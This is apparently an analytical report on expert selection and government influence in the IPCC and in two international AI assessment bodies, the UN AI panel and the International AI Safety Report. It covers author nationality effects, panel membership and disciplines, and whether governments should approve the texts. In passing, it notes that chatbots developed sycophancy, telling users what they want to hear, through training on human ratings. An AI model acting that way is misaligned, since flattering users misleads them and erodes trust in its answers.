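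Brysse and colleagues compared predictions with events, while the preprint compares one document with another. Pielke, a political scientist and longstanding critic of the IPCC, thinks the preprint refutes Brysse and colleagues, but the two studies could both be right. If the scientists' original range is too low, a summary can emphasise the top of that range and still underestimate what happens.

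The preprint's design also can't show whether governments caused the shift. Galiani and colleagues treat the lead authors and governments as jointly producing the Summary for Policymakers from the technical summary. Between those two texts, the authors choose what to include, governments comment, the authors revise, and the session approves the result. Any of these steps could have made the text more severe. To separate their effects, researchers would have to score the draft that governments received, the version that entered the session and the approved text. The IPCC's rules require it to publish the drafts it sends out for formal review, so researchers could do much of this for recent assessments.

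Scoring matched claims also misses deletions, because a finding that governments removed has no counterpart in the final summary. The figures cut in Berlin would not have counted as a shift in either direction. So the preprint may be right that the remaining numbers lean towards the severe end, even if governments have removed or blurred statements about who is responsible and what should replace fossil fuels. The shift was greatest in the fourth assessment, when Working Group II's session made the heaviest cuts and objections from China and Saudi Arabia reportedly lowered the stated certainty of a finding. This makes it more likely that the authors' choice of emphasis explains part of the shift, but only comparing the drafts could confirm it.

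### The dispute over the AR7 timetable

Governments also decide when to approve each report, and they have struggled to agree on the timing for AR7. Under the Paris Agreement, they review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake". They approved AR6's synthesis report in March 2023, in time for the first stocktake. The European Union, small island states and others want all three of AR7's Working Group reports ready for the second, due in 2028. Countries including India, China and Saudi Arabia have objected that this would rush the work and give developing countries too little time to take part.

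The approval procedure partly supports this objection. Governments must normally have at least eight weeks to review a full draft, and they later comment again on the summary. Under the IPCC's rules, co-chairs should also avoid overlaps between the reviews of different reports, or between reviews and the main UN climate talks. With three reports due close together, a ministry with one or two climate officials would struggle to read them all. Of the 19 focal points from developing countries and economies in transition that replied to an IPCC survey, six said their governments had reviewed nothing from the third or fourth assessment.

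But a later date would also suit governments that prefer a stocktake without a new assessment, and delay is a familiar tactic in approval sessions. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, because both would lead a government to ask for a later date.

Governments failed to agree on the timetable in Sofia in 2024, and again in Hangzhou and Lima in 2025. In Hangzhou they did agree on the outlines of the three reports, so the Bureaus could choose authors, but the authors started work without an agreed approval date. The budget dispute that halted the October 2026 plenary now also puts at risk the travel funds that pay for many delegates from developing countries to attend approval sessions.

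## Does who writes the report change what it says?

Who writes an IPCC report probably does affect what it says, but researchers have measured only a small part of the effect. The most direct evidence concerns nationality. In AR6's report on cutting emissions, authors were more likely to change the summary at a government's request when more of the academics responsible for the passage worked in that government's country. Favouritism is only one possible reason. Claims that having more anthropologists, more women or more people from poor countries as authors would produce a different report rest mainly on inference.

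### How often authors accept governments' comments

Before an approval session, governments send written comments on the draft summary, and the authors decide what to do with each one. Crippa and Bayer studied these decisions for Working Group III's AR6 summary, which received 4,954 comments. They left out comments from the European Union, purely editorial ones, and any that made several points or referred to several passages. Two research assistants then checked the remaining 3,646 by comparing the draft with the revised text. They counted a comment as accepted if the authors made any change that addressed it, and separately recorded whether any text was deleted as a result.

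The authors accepted 31% of the comments, and 8% led to a deletion. For example, they agreed to India's request to delete the word "potential" from one paragraph but rejected Norway's request to delete the reference to industry's "remaining" emissions. Australia had 43% of its comments accepted, and the United States and Germany 37% each. All three had many authors on the report, but Belgium and Saint Lucia, which had few or none, also had a high share of their comments accepted.

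Crippa and Bayer seem to overstate the political influence on the summary when they call it substantial because governments got well over 1,000 changes to the draft. Many accepted comments simply improve the text. For example, the United States asked why solar and onshore wind had about the same capacity when wind supplied twice as much of the world's electricity. The IPCC's authors added an explanation to the caption, and the comment counted as accepted. Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, examined the reviews of the fourth and fifth assessments and concluded that the comments made a valuable contribution to the science. Several of them had helped to run the IPCC's work, so they may have been inclined to think well of it.

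Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, found that governments try to influence the IPCC's statements to suit their positions in climate negotiations. If some governments' comments are more likely to persuade IPCC authors, the summary could still favour those governments' interests without anyone breaking a rule.

### How much difference nationality makes

Countries with many authors also tend to have well-staffed ministries whose officials write good English, and their comments might succeed for those reasons alone. Crippa and Bayer therefore compared comments from the same country with each other. Every passage in the summary cites the chapters it draws on, so they could calculate what share of those chapters' authors worked in the commenting country. The figure that the United States asked about drew on two chapters with 24 authors in total. Three of them worked at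 American universities, so the American share was 12.5%.

The researchers then tested whether a country's comments did better on passages where it had more of its own academics. In their model, the probability that the authors accept a comment is

*β* × *s* + *c* + *p*

where *s* is the share of authors from the commenting country, in percent. The term *c* is different for each country and covers anything that helps its comments everywhere, such as fluent English. The term *p* is different for each passage and covers anything that makes it easier for every government to change, such as unclear drafting. The number *β* is the effect of having more authors from the commenting country, once the model has allowed for both.

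| Authors counted | Extra chance of acceptance | Extra chance of a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| University academics | 0.7 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Academics and staff of research institutes | 0.5 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Everyone else, such as officials and company staff | 0.5 (0.3) | 0.0 (0.2) |

The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of each additional 1% of authors from the commenting country. The standard errors, in brackets, show how uncertain each estimate is.

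For example, British academics made up 12% of the team that wrote one paragraph on energy demand. Crippa and Bayer estimate that this made a British comment on the paragraph about nine percentage points more likely to succeed than it would have been with no British academics on the team. Multiplying 12 by 0.7 gives 8.4, but they used the unrounded estimate.

The model predicts a 63% chance of acceptance when about a third of the authors are academics from the commenting country, which is the top of the range, and 43% when none are. The 43% includes a country effect and a passage effect, so it is not the actual acceptance rate for such comments, and it would be different for another country or passage. The overall acceptance rate was 31%, and a simpler model without those effects gives 29% for comments from countries with no academics on the team. The 20-point gap would be the same for any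 country or passage, because the model adds the effects together.

It is also unusual for a country to have a third of the authors. The United States had more than any other country, but only 23 of the report's 237, or about 10%. At that share, its advantage would be around seven percentage points, or roughly 40 of the 540 comments it sent. An effect of this size could matter for a disputed sentence, but it would hardly transform the summary.

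The result for accepted comments held up in most of the researchers' checks, including when they left out each country in turn. They also found that governments were no more likely to comment on passages written by their own academics, which makes it less likely that governments had placed authors where they wanted influence. The result for deletions is much weaker. The predicted probability doubles from 4% to 8% over the full range, but the estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

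A country's comments were about seven percentage points more likely to be accepted when the chapter teams included at least one academic from that country. The effect fell to four points when the researchers counted only the summary's listed authors. This casts some doubt on favouritism as the explanation, because those authors presumably had the most say over the summary's wording, and we would expect favouritism to produce a larger effect among them.

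### Favouritism or shared knowledge?

Crippa and Bayer think the cause is career incentives, which would influence authors even without pressure from governments. An author who helps their home government might later win a seat on a national commission. An author who works on carbon removal might also welcome a request to give it more space, since governments use IPCC reports when they decide which research to fund.

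To test the idea, the researchers invited all 1,201 AR5 and AR6 authors to take a survey in late 2025, and 225 (19%) responded. About 60% said they joined the IPCC partly to become more visible as experts, 27% wanted to shape the funding of climate research, and 26% wanted a track record for future appointments. Two thirds thought that IPCC reports influence research priorities in their country. These answers suggest that authors have something to gain, but they don't show that anyone accepted a comment for that reason. The researchers also asked whether authors accept government comments to promote their own research, and the median answer was "rather implausible". Authors might be reluctant to admit to this. But Crippa and Bayer also acknowledge that governments can't see which IPCC author accepted a comment, so accepting one is a poor way to show loyalty.

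In an experiment within the survey, authors read six invented IPCC statements, each with an invented government comment, and said whether they would change the text. The researchers randomly varied whether the comment appeared to come from the government of the country where the author worked. Authors accepted about five percentage points fewer of the comments that appeared to come from that government, whereas favouritism would have led them to accept more. The difference is small enough to be chance. Only 167 authors completed the experiment, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed about 400 to detect an effect of that size. The drop was 18 points among the 19 respondents who worked outside research, but that group is too small to support a conclusion.

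Crippa and Bayer suggest that the experiment removed the conditions that make favouritism possible. Real authors decide in teams and can point to the full report to justify a change, whereas each survey respondent had to decide alone and may have been anxious to look impartial. They admit they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

Both findings fit at least as well with another explanation, that governments send better comments on the subjects their own academics write about. In the experiment, the same comment appeared under different countries' names, so the quality of comments couldn't differ by country as it could in the real review. If Brazil has unusually good specialists in biofuels, for example, Brazilian academics would be more likely to write the passages on biofuels, and Brazilian officials would be more likely to send well-informed comments on them. Authors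 of any nationality might accept those comments on their merits. The country term in the model can't remove this advantage, because the advantage applies only to some passages. Authors may also know their own country's data, which would make it easier for them to confirm that their government's correction is right. The researchers allowed for the length, readability and vocabulary of the comments, but not for whether the comments were correct.

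Academics also write some "government" comments. Palutikof and colleagues note that some governments recruit reviewers from universities and collate their comments. *Innovating the IPCC review process*, by van der Veer, Visser and colleagues, describes how the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency used PhD students to review Working Group II's entire second draft for AR5. An author who receives such a comment may be reading the views of a colleague from the same small field, and may well agree. *The Politics of Personal Ties in International Climate Science*, an earlier conference abstract by Bayer and Crippa, proposed something closer to this, that authors and officials had studied or worked at the same places.

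Direct pressure from governments is also harder to rule out than Crippa and Bayer suggest. They argue that it would show up most clearly among officials and others outside research, for whom they found no reliable effect. But the estimate for that group was 0.5, not far below the 0.7 for academics, and it was less certain partly because the group is small. When they dropped the comments their assistants had disagreed about, both estimates were 0.6 and both were statistically significant.

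The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a country's comments succeed more often where it has more academics among the authors, but much weaker evidence that authors are biased. Independent experts could help settle whether they are by rating a sample of the comments without knowing which government sent them. If comments from authors' home governments were no better than the rest but still succeeded more often, favouritism would be the likelier explanation.

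### Do specialists get their subject into the report?

Comments can change a sentence, but authors also decide which research to include. The clearest study of this choice is about Indigenous peoples. Hughes (2024) cites this study in *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC* as one of the criticisms that the IPCC's managers have used to make gradual changes.

In 2011, while AR5 was in preparation, the geographer James Ford and colleagues looked up the publications of all 309 authors and review editors of Working Group II's report. They reported in 2012 that nine (2.9%) had published research on climate change and Indigenous peoples. These nine worked on six of the 30 chapters, and none worked on the chapters about Asia, Australasia, or Central and South America. Ford and colleagues predicted that the report would neglect the subject unless the IPCC brought in other specialists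 as contributors and reviewers.

Four years later, Ford and a different group of colleagues checked the published report. It mentioned Indigenous peoples and their knowledge 382 times, and these mentions were 60% more common than in the fourth assessment. But about 70% of the passages were general statements without details or examples, and two thirds gave the subject a single sentence. The report often listed Indigenous peoples among vulnerable groups, but said little about colonialism or the loss of land, which help explain why they are vulnerable. Chapters whose authors had published on the subject covered it more often and in more depth.

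The pattern is less consistent from chapter to chapter. The six chapters with a specialist made up a fifth of the chapters and contained about 40% of all the mentions. Most of these came from two chapters with two specialists each, on polar regions (59 mentions) and human security (58). But the chapter on land and freshwater ecosystems had no mentions despite having a specialist, and the Australasia chapter had 38 without one.

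The subject of a chapter could also explain much of the pattern. A chapter on the Arctic would have to discuss the people who live there, no matter who wrote it, and the Bureau would look for authors who knew about them. The specialists and the coverage may therefore both follow from the outline that governments approved. The specialists probably added depth, since they would know research that others might miss, but a count of mentions can't show how much.

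Reviewers could in theory make up for missing authors. Ford and colleagues found that only 115 of the 37,185 comments on Working Group II's part of the fourth assessment concerned Indigenous peoples. The report's authors accepted 98 of them (85%), so the main problem was that few reviewers raised the subject.

The reviewers had much the same imbalance as the authors. Palutikof and colleagues report that at least 80% of expert reviewers in every Working Group of the fourth assessment came from developed countries. Reviewers also covered the drafts unevenly. The first draft of AR5's chapter on Central and South America received only 391 comments, almost half of them from the Working Group's own support staff. Reviewers commented more on the early parts of chapters than on later ones, so a specialised topic near the end could escape close attention.

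### Discipline, region and gender

The best evidence that authors' disciplines affect what a report says is that Working Group III's reports cite modellers' work heavily, and many of the same modellers helped to write them. We would expect this if authors favour research they know. But governments want scenarios, so a team of sociologists might have had to cite many of the same papers. Modelling's share of the references also fell in AR6 although the leading modellers' share of authorship did not, so the available literature and the chapter outlines must matter as well as who is on the team.

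The argument about region has a similar weakness. Hughes writes that, according to existing research, uneven participation leaves gaps in the reports' coverage of some of the countries most vulnerable to climate change. But a country with few climate scientists will have both few authors and few published papers to assess. Appointing more of its citizens would help only if they could find relevant work that the current authors miss, such as work in other languages.

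Government delegates from poorer countries affected the text when they objected to the second assessment's monetary values for human life. They were not authors, but the case makes it plausible that a more varied author team would have noticed the problem earlier.

On gender, the surveys covered how colleagues treated women and whether women felt able to contribute, but they did not test whether teams with more women assessed different research or reached different conclusions.

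## How do the AI panels choose their experts, and who is missing?

The two main AI bodies choose their experts differently from the IPCC. Experts applied directly to the UN for seats on its AI panel, and the Secretary-General picked 40 for the General Assembly to appoint. The British government named Yoshua Bengio chair of the International AI Safety Report. He leads about 30 writers, and governments nominate only the report's advisers. The UN panel is about as balanced by nationality and gender as the AR7 author teams, but four in five of its members work in computer science or AI. Nearly all of the Safety Report's writers work in Europe or North America.

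### How the UN filled its 40 seats

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations article on the panel, he recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating the experts, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under a June draft (United Nations, 2025), the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and the panel could have at most two members of any nationality. The 17 July draft (United Nations, 2025) dropped both rules and limited only the number of members with the same affiliation. The UN General Assembly's final resolution restored both rules, kept the limit on affiliation, and barred employees of the UN system from the panel.

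The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants filled in a form and emailed a CV of up to three pages, in English, for an unpaid position. The UN wanted people who work on AI itself, people who apply it in fields such as health or agriculture, and people in "related fields", including ethics, international law and public policy.

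Applicants didn't need a nomination, so no focal point could keep them off the list, but some governments screened people anyway. In Algeria, the University of Jijel's *Call for Applications* told researchers to submit their files by 20 October so that a senior official at the ministry of higher education could validate the files before the researchers applied to the UN. It also capped the number of applications from each region. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* describes the same "national validation step". An Algerian could still have applied directly to the UN, but someone who works for a state university might hesitate to bypass the ministry.

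More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's AI panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 of the applicants. He called the three bodies' work an "independent review" in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. About 1.5% of applicants got a place, compared with 18% of nominees for the IPCC's AR7, but governments and observer organisations had already filtered those nominees.

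The same three bodies now supply staff for the panel's secretariat, which the digital office coordinates. Oweke writes that governments had wanted to keep the UN's agencies at a distance because those agencies compete with one another for mandates and money. An agency that helps choose the experts could favour people who support its work. Nothing the UN has published suggests that this happened, or would allow an outsider to check whether it did.

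Candidates also had to disclose any interests that might affect their impartiality. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the public has seen no declarations from individual members. This matters because four members work mainly for large American technology companies, and *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported links between the panel and people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic.

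### The vote and the American objection

The General Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members. On 12 February 2026, 117 countries voted for the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

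The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Lovelace also urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. She mainly objected to what the panel might lead to.

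Lovelace's complaint that the selection was not transparent has more substance. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but its FAQ doesn't break the applicants down by country, gender or discipline. The UN could answer much of the complaint by publishing these figures and, like the IPCC, showing governments the names. The US government would probably have opposed the panel anyway.

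Ukraine abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject him alone. Mexico praised the list for its "solid balance" of disciplines and regions.

The members elected their own co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. IPCC Working Groups follow the same rule, but governments elect their co-chairs.

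### How the Safety Report recruits

The first version of the Safety Report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024), had 75 contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists these advisers, who include officials as well as academics. Canada nominated its chief science advisor, Australia the chief scientist of its national research agency, and Brazil a university professor.

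In the current edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name 29 countries and three international organisations that nominated advisers. The United States is not among them. The advisers give "technical feedback only". Another 33 people wrote the report: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Bengio and colleagues describe how the writers work but give no criteria for choosing them and mention no call for applications.

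Outside specialists read early drafts of each part. A full draft then goes to the government-nominated advisers, 24 senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writers and the chair decide which comments to use, and the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the result.

Nine of the secretariat's 14 staff work for the British government's AI Security Institute and five for Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The IPCC's support units have similar ties to a co-chair's institution. But the Safety Report has only one chair, while an IPCC co-chair shares the choice of authors with a second co-chair and a Bureau.

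| | IPCC authors (AR7) | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members | Experts apply themselves, and governments may nominate | No stated procedure for writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers |
| Who selects | Each Working Group's Bureau | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | No stated procedure for writers; the chair leads the team |
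| How many | 664 | 40 | 33 writers, plus advisers from over 30 countries and organisations |
| For how long | One report | Three years | One edition, about a year |
| Who can veto an expert | No government | No single government; the Assembly voted on the whole list | No stated veto |

The IPCC has enough authors to put people from developing countries on every chapter. Its AR7 authors come from 111 countries, while the UN AI panel's members come from 37, none of them in Central Asia or a Pacific island state. Before governments settled the panel's design, the *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a smaller central committee of experts, four working groups of other specialists, and a council of 40 governments. The UN did not adopt this plan, but the panel could still fill some of the gaps by creating working groups and consulting outsiders informally, though the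 people it consults would have no vote.

### Where the members come from

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a nationality and a short biography for each of the 40 members. The table sorts them by nationality into the UN's regional groups for elections. Türkiye, Israel, Australia and North America count as Western.

| Regional group | Members | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 7 |
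| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 3 |
| Africa | 8 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 19 |

Women make up 48% of the panel and 46% of AR7's authors. Twenty panel members, or 50%, come from the global South, the same share as among AR7's authors in Tandon's figures. The panel count here includes Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Asia except Japan, South Korea, Israel and Türkiye.

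Fewer of them work in the South. According to biographies and press reports, ten of the 20 work in a southern country and six at universities in Europe or North America. The biographies don't make clear where the other four, including Ressa, work. Between 25% and 35% of the whole panel therefore works in the South, compared with 42% of AR7's authors. The difference is clearest among the eight members from Africa, four of whom are professors in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States.

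The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noticed the same shift and linked it to Africa's "brain drain", but argued that people who move abroad don't lose their identities and may gain useful experience. That is true of at least some members. Tegawendé Bissyandé, the professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Counting members by workplace probably understates how well someone in that position knows what African researchers lack. But citizenship is a poor measure if the aim is to include people who live with slow connections and little computing power.

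Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* made the opposite criticism, warning that the limit of two members per nationality could exclude world-class researchers. American companies develop many of the leading models, so a panel chosen purely for expertise would surely have had more than two Americans. The limit kept out American citizens more than American institutions. The UN lists eight members with posts at American universities, two of them at Princeton. This reduces the loss of expertise, but it also means that the panel is more American than its members' nationalities suggest.

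Corbera and colleagues found that many of AR5's mitigation authors had trained in the United States or Britain. The same may be true of the AI panels' members, but only five of their biographies name the university that awarded a doctorate, three of them American and two British. Five is too few to draw a conclusion from, especially since people are more likely to mention a famous university. The UN has every applicant's CV, so it could publish a proper count.

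Little is known about how much say each member has. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online in the three months before it published its preliminary report in July. In the IPCC's Working Group I, authors from developing countries were less likely to see advantages in online work. According to a UN transcript of the launch briefing, Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. But a co-chair would be unlikely to announce a disagreement at a launch, and nobody seems to have surveyed the members as Connors and colleagues surveyed the IPCC's authors.

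The Safety Report is much less international. Its contributor list gives workplaces but no nationalities. Of the 31 writers who list an organisation, only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, appears to work for one outside Europe and North America. Some of the others may be citizens of southern countries, but by workplace the team looks more like the IPCC of 1990 than the AR7 author team. The senior advisers include two researchers in China, one in Brazil and one in Chile, and governments such as Kenya, India and Indonesia nominated members of the advisory panel. People from poorer countries therefore take part mostly by commenting on drafts, which helps only if they raise the subjects the writers have missed.

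### Are computer scientists the economists of AI?

Thirty-two of the UN AI panel's 40 members work mainly in computer science, AI or data science, judging by their biographies. The other eight are two physicists, a physician, an economist, a philosopher, a specialist in AI regulation, a researcher on children's rights online and a journalist. A few cases are debatable, but reclassifying them would not change the overall pattern. Computer scientists hold 80% of the seats, whereas economists and engineers together made up about half of AR5's mitigation authors. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute sees a "clear bias towards computer science and engineering" in the panel.

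Some of this is expected, since AI is a product of computer science. About a third of the 32 also work on how people use AI or what it does to society. For example, Aleksandra Korolova of Princeton has a joint post in computer science and public affairs. Another member, Mennatallah El-Assady, says in NE Herald's *Putting humans at the centre* that the panel is "not just focusing on AI as a mathematical or algorithmic field".

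But the panel's subject is much wider than computer science. Only the first of the seven areas in its report is about the science of AI itself. The others include the economy, human rights and democracy, child safety, and governance. The panel has one economist. With only one, the IPCC's Working Group III would have had trouble judging what its scenarios cost.

The members' disciplines can also affect how long they think governments should wait for evidence. At the launch, a Reuters reporter asked why the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank did not seem more worried about the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. Bengio replied that economists have a rigorous tradition of letting data accumulate. Studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, and by then the technology has moved on, so Bengio thought such caution might no longer be appropriate. Ressa objected that the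 economists were not silent, that the panel's report drew on their work, and that they were being honest about an uncertain subject.

Both had a point. Bengio added that economists often disagree because they expect AI to be able to do different things in a few years, and computer scientists may know more about that. But a panel with ten economists might have stressed that the measured effects on jobs are still small. The actual panel still named labour markets as an area where science can't yet support confident conclusions, which suggests that one economist was enough to get the doubt recorded.

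The best-supported complaint about the IPCC's mitigation reports was that modellers helped to assess their own models. On an AI panel, the equivalent would be researchers assessing their own tests and systems. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the UN report's 386 references are to the panel members' own work, as Gusheva and colleagues did for modellers. Without that count, the share of computer scientists on the panel shows only that the problem is possible.

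### What other experts and affected people could add

The children's rights researcher Sonia Livingstone presented some of the panel's evidence at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026) quotes her as saying that in 11 countries of the global South, up to one child per classroom reported that someone had used AI to make sexually explicit fake images of them. Researchers had to ask children to find this out, since no test of a model's abilities would have revealed it. Ressa thought the report's strongest policy claim was in the section on human rights and democracy, where the panel argues that governments should focus less on removing individual posts and more on how platforms target and amplify content.

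Asked what would fill the gaps in the evidence, Bengio also called for independent studies by social scientists and psychologists, for instance on children's emotional attachment to chatbots. A panel that only assesses published work can't conduct such studies, but members from those fields would know sooner which studies exist and which are missing.

None of the 40 biographies describes its subject as a lawyer, although Neznamov works on AI regulation. Lawyers could help with the question of who is liable when an AI system causes harm, a main theme of the second day in Geneva. They have also become more important to the UN AI panel because the Safety Report no longer covers privacy and copyright, which are largely legal subjects. Bengio and colleagues dropped both from the 2026 edition, along with bias and environmental effects, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, and they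 refer readers to bodies such as the UN AI panel for broader concerns.

Neither body reserves seats for people affected by AI. The UN's criteria include "outstanding expertise", which makes it hard for a worker who labels training data or an illustrator who has lost commissions to qualify. The IPCC also appoints only experts, but delegates from developing countries once caught a value judgement that its authors had missed. People who label data might catch similar judgements in a report on AI. The Safety Report's draft goes to 30 civil society organisations, but none is a trade union. Asking unions and other affected groups to review drafts would be easier than appointing them, and they would probably catch the more obvious omissions.

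### Does the UN report hide human responsibility?

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of the UN AI panel's report. The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and Salvaggio objects that no human appears in the definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, wrote in 2019 that AI pursues "human-defined objectives", but dropped the phrase in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 still refers to design, describing AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel's definition mentions neither designers nor objectives.

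Salvaggio finds the same problem throughout the report. The panel writes that chatbots have developed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but companies strengthened the habit by training them on human ratings, and executives released them anyway. The panel also calls human-labelled data a "bottleneck" for developers but hardly mentions the labellers or their working conditions. Governments with no AI researchers of their own may rely on this report, so Salvaggio fears it will lead them to regulate "AI" and overlook the companies that make it.

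Salvaggio's complaint is partly about membership. Salvaggio attributes the definition to Bengio's concern with existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. In Salvaggio's view, that concern draws attention to what AI might do and away from who built it.

The history of the definition doesn't support this explanation very well. The OECD removed "human-defined" objectives from the definition three years before the panel wrote its report. Computer scientists, including those with no interest in existential risk, have also long described machine learning as learning from experience. If the panel's make-up affected the wording, the more likely cause is the training most members share. A lawyer would probably have asked earlier what the definition meant for liability.

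The report also says more about the people behind AI than Salvaggio's title suggests. Its executive summary says that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Salvaggio approvingly quotes a passage saying that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm. At the launch, Bengio said that AI was "not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules and incentives they can change. The criticism of individual sentences still seems fair, and the panel could easily fix them. Where it writes that chatbots developed a habit, it could add that companies' training methods produced the habit, whether or not anyone intended it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page gives May 2027 as the date of the next annual report.

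Salvaggio recommends the IPCC as a model because it attributes global warming to human activity. But the IPCC attributes it to humanity as a whole, and governments would not even let the AR5 summary classify countries by income. Naming the companies responsible for particular harms would go further than the IPCC usually does.

### Too much catastrophe, or too little?

Critics such as Salvaggio think the panel's leaders give catastrophic risk too much attention, and see warnings about all-powerful AI as free advertising for the companies that sell it. They can point to some of the launch statements. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science can't currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm".

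Pouget and colleagues had feared the opposite, that a scientist-led panel inside the UN would water down the material on risks. Ressa's account of the drafting somewhat supports this fear. Forty people from different backgrounds had to agree, so they moved "toward the center" and away from the most alarming claims. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Brysse and colleagues described a similar caution among climate scientists.

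The text doesn't clearly support either complaint. The executive summary has three paragraphs on risks: one on present harms such as fake sexual images and cyberattacks, one on possible catastrophes and loss of control, and one on the unequal distribution of risks and power. Whether one paragraph in three is too much depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and readers can't tell what the members think about that. The members say only that the report reflects a "broad consensus" and that nobody has to endorse every point. Tech Policy Press complains that this smooths over disagreements, which the panel is supposed to document. If five members think a catastrophe is likely and ten think the subject is a distraction, governments would learn more from knowing this than from reading a compromise. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the British representative asked them to agree on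 how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

The Safety Report emphasizes severe risks by design. The governments at Bletchley asked for a report on advanced AI, and the 2026 edition concentrates on advanced AI more than before. Anyone who reads only this report will get a lopsided view of AI's effects, but it states the limits of its scope clearly. Readers who want broader coverage can turn to the UN AI panel, provided the two bodies do offer separate judgements.

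### One scientist at the head of both

Bengio has chaired the Safety Report since the British government commissioned it in 2023 and now co-chairs the UN AI panel. Two other members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a research organisation, and has campaigned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI.

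This makes agreement between the two bodies weaker evidence than it looks. If the Safety Report and the UN AI panel both warn that developers can't reliably control their systems, a minister might treat these as independent findings, although one person helped to lead both. Some ideas appear in both reports, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late. The idea is sensible, and the UN AI panel might have adopted it under any co-chair, but it also supports the case for early action that Bengio makes elsewhere.

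The IPCC limits its co-chairs to one term. The Safety Report's published account of how it works includes no such limit, and Bengio has already led two full editions and an interim one.

There are good reasons for the overlap. Bengio is the world's most cited computer scientist, according to the UN, and had already run a similar assessment. That experience probably helped the UN AI panel finish a report within three months of its first meeting. The overlap also makes it easier to divide the subject between the two bodies. The panel's members elected Bengio themselves, and Ressa, whose main concern is disinformation, has equal rank. As a co-chair, Bengio has one vote among 40 and can't impose his view on the rest.

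The case for a change is stronger at the Safety Report, where a single chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. Adding a second chair from a developing country, with a background in law or social science, would broaden the report more than adding another adviser to its already long list.

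## Should governments approve what an AI panel says?

No government can block or rewrite a sentence in either of the main AI reports. Supporters of a right of approval think governments are more likely to act on findings they have agreed to. Opponents expect it to slow the reports down and let powerful countries remove whatever they dislike. The evidence favors the opponents, since IPCC governments have used approval to delete findings, and little suggests that approving a text makes a government act on it. Even without that right, governments could have much more say than they do now, for example by commenting on drafts or choosing some of the questions.

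### What say governments have now

Governments control who sits on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but not what it writes. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the panel's co-chairs meet the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". They also present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The resolution does not provide for governments to see a draft, and the United Nations states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The panel says it had "full discretion" over its July 2026 report and that each member has promised not to take instructions from any government.

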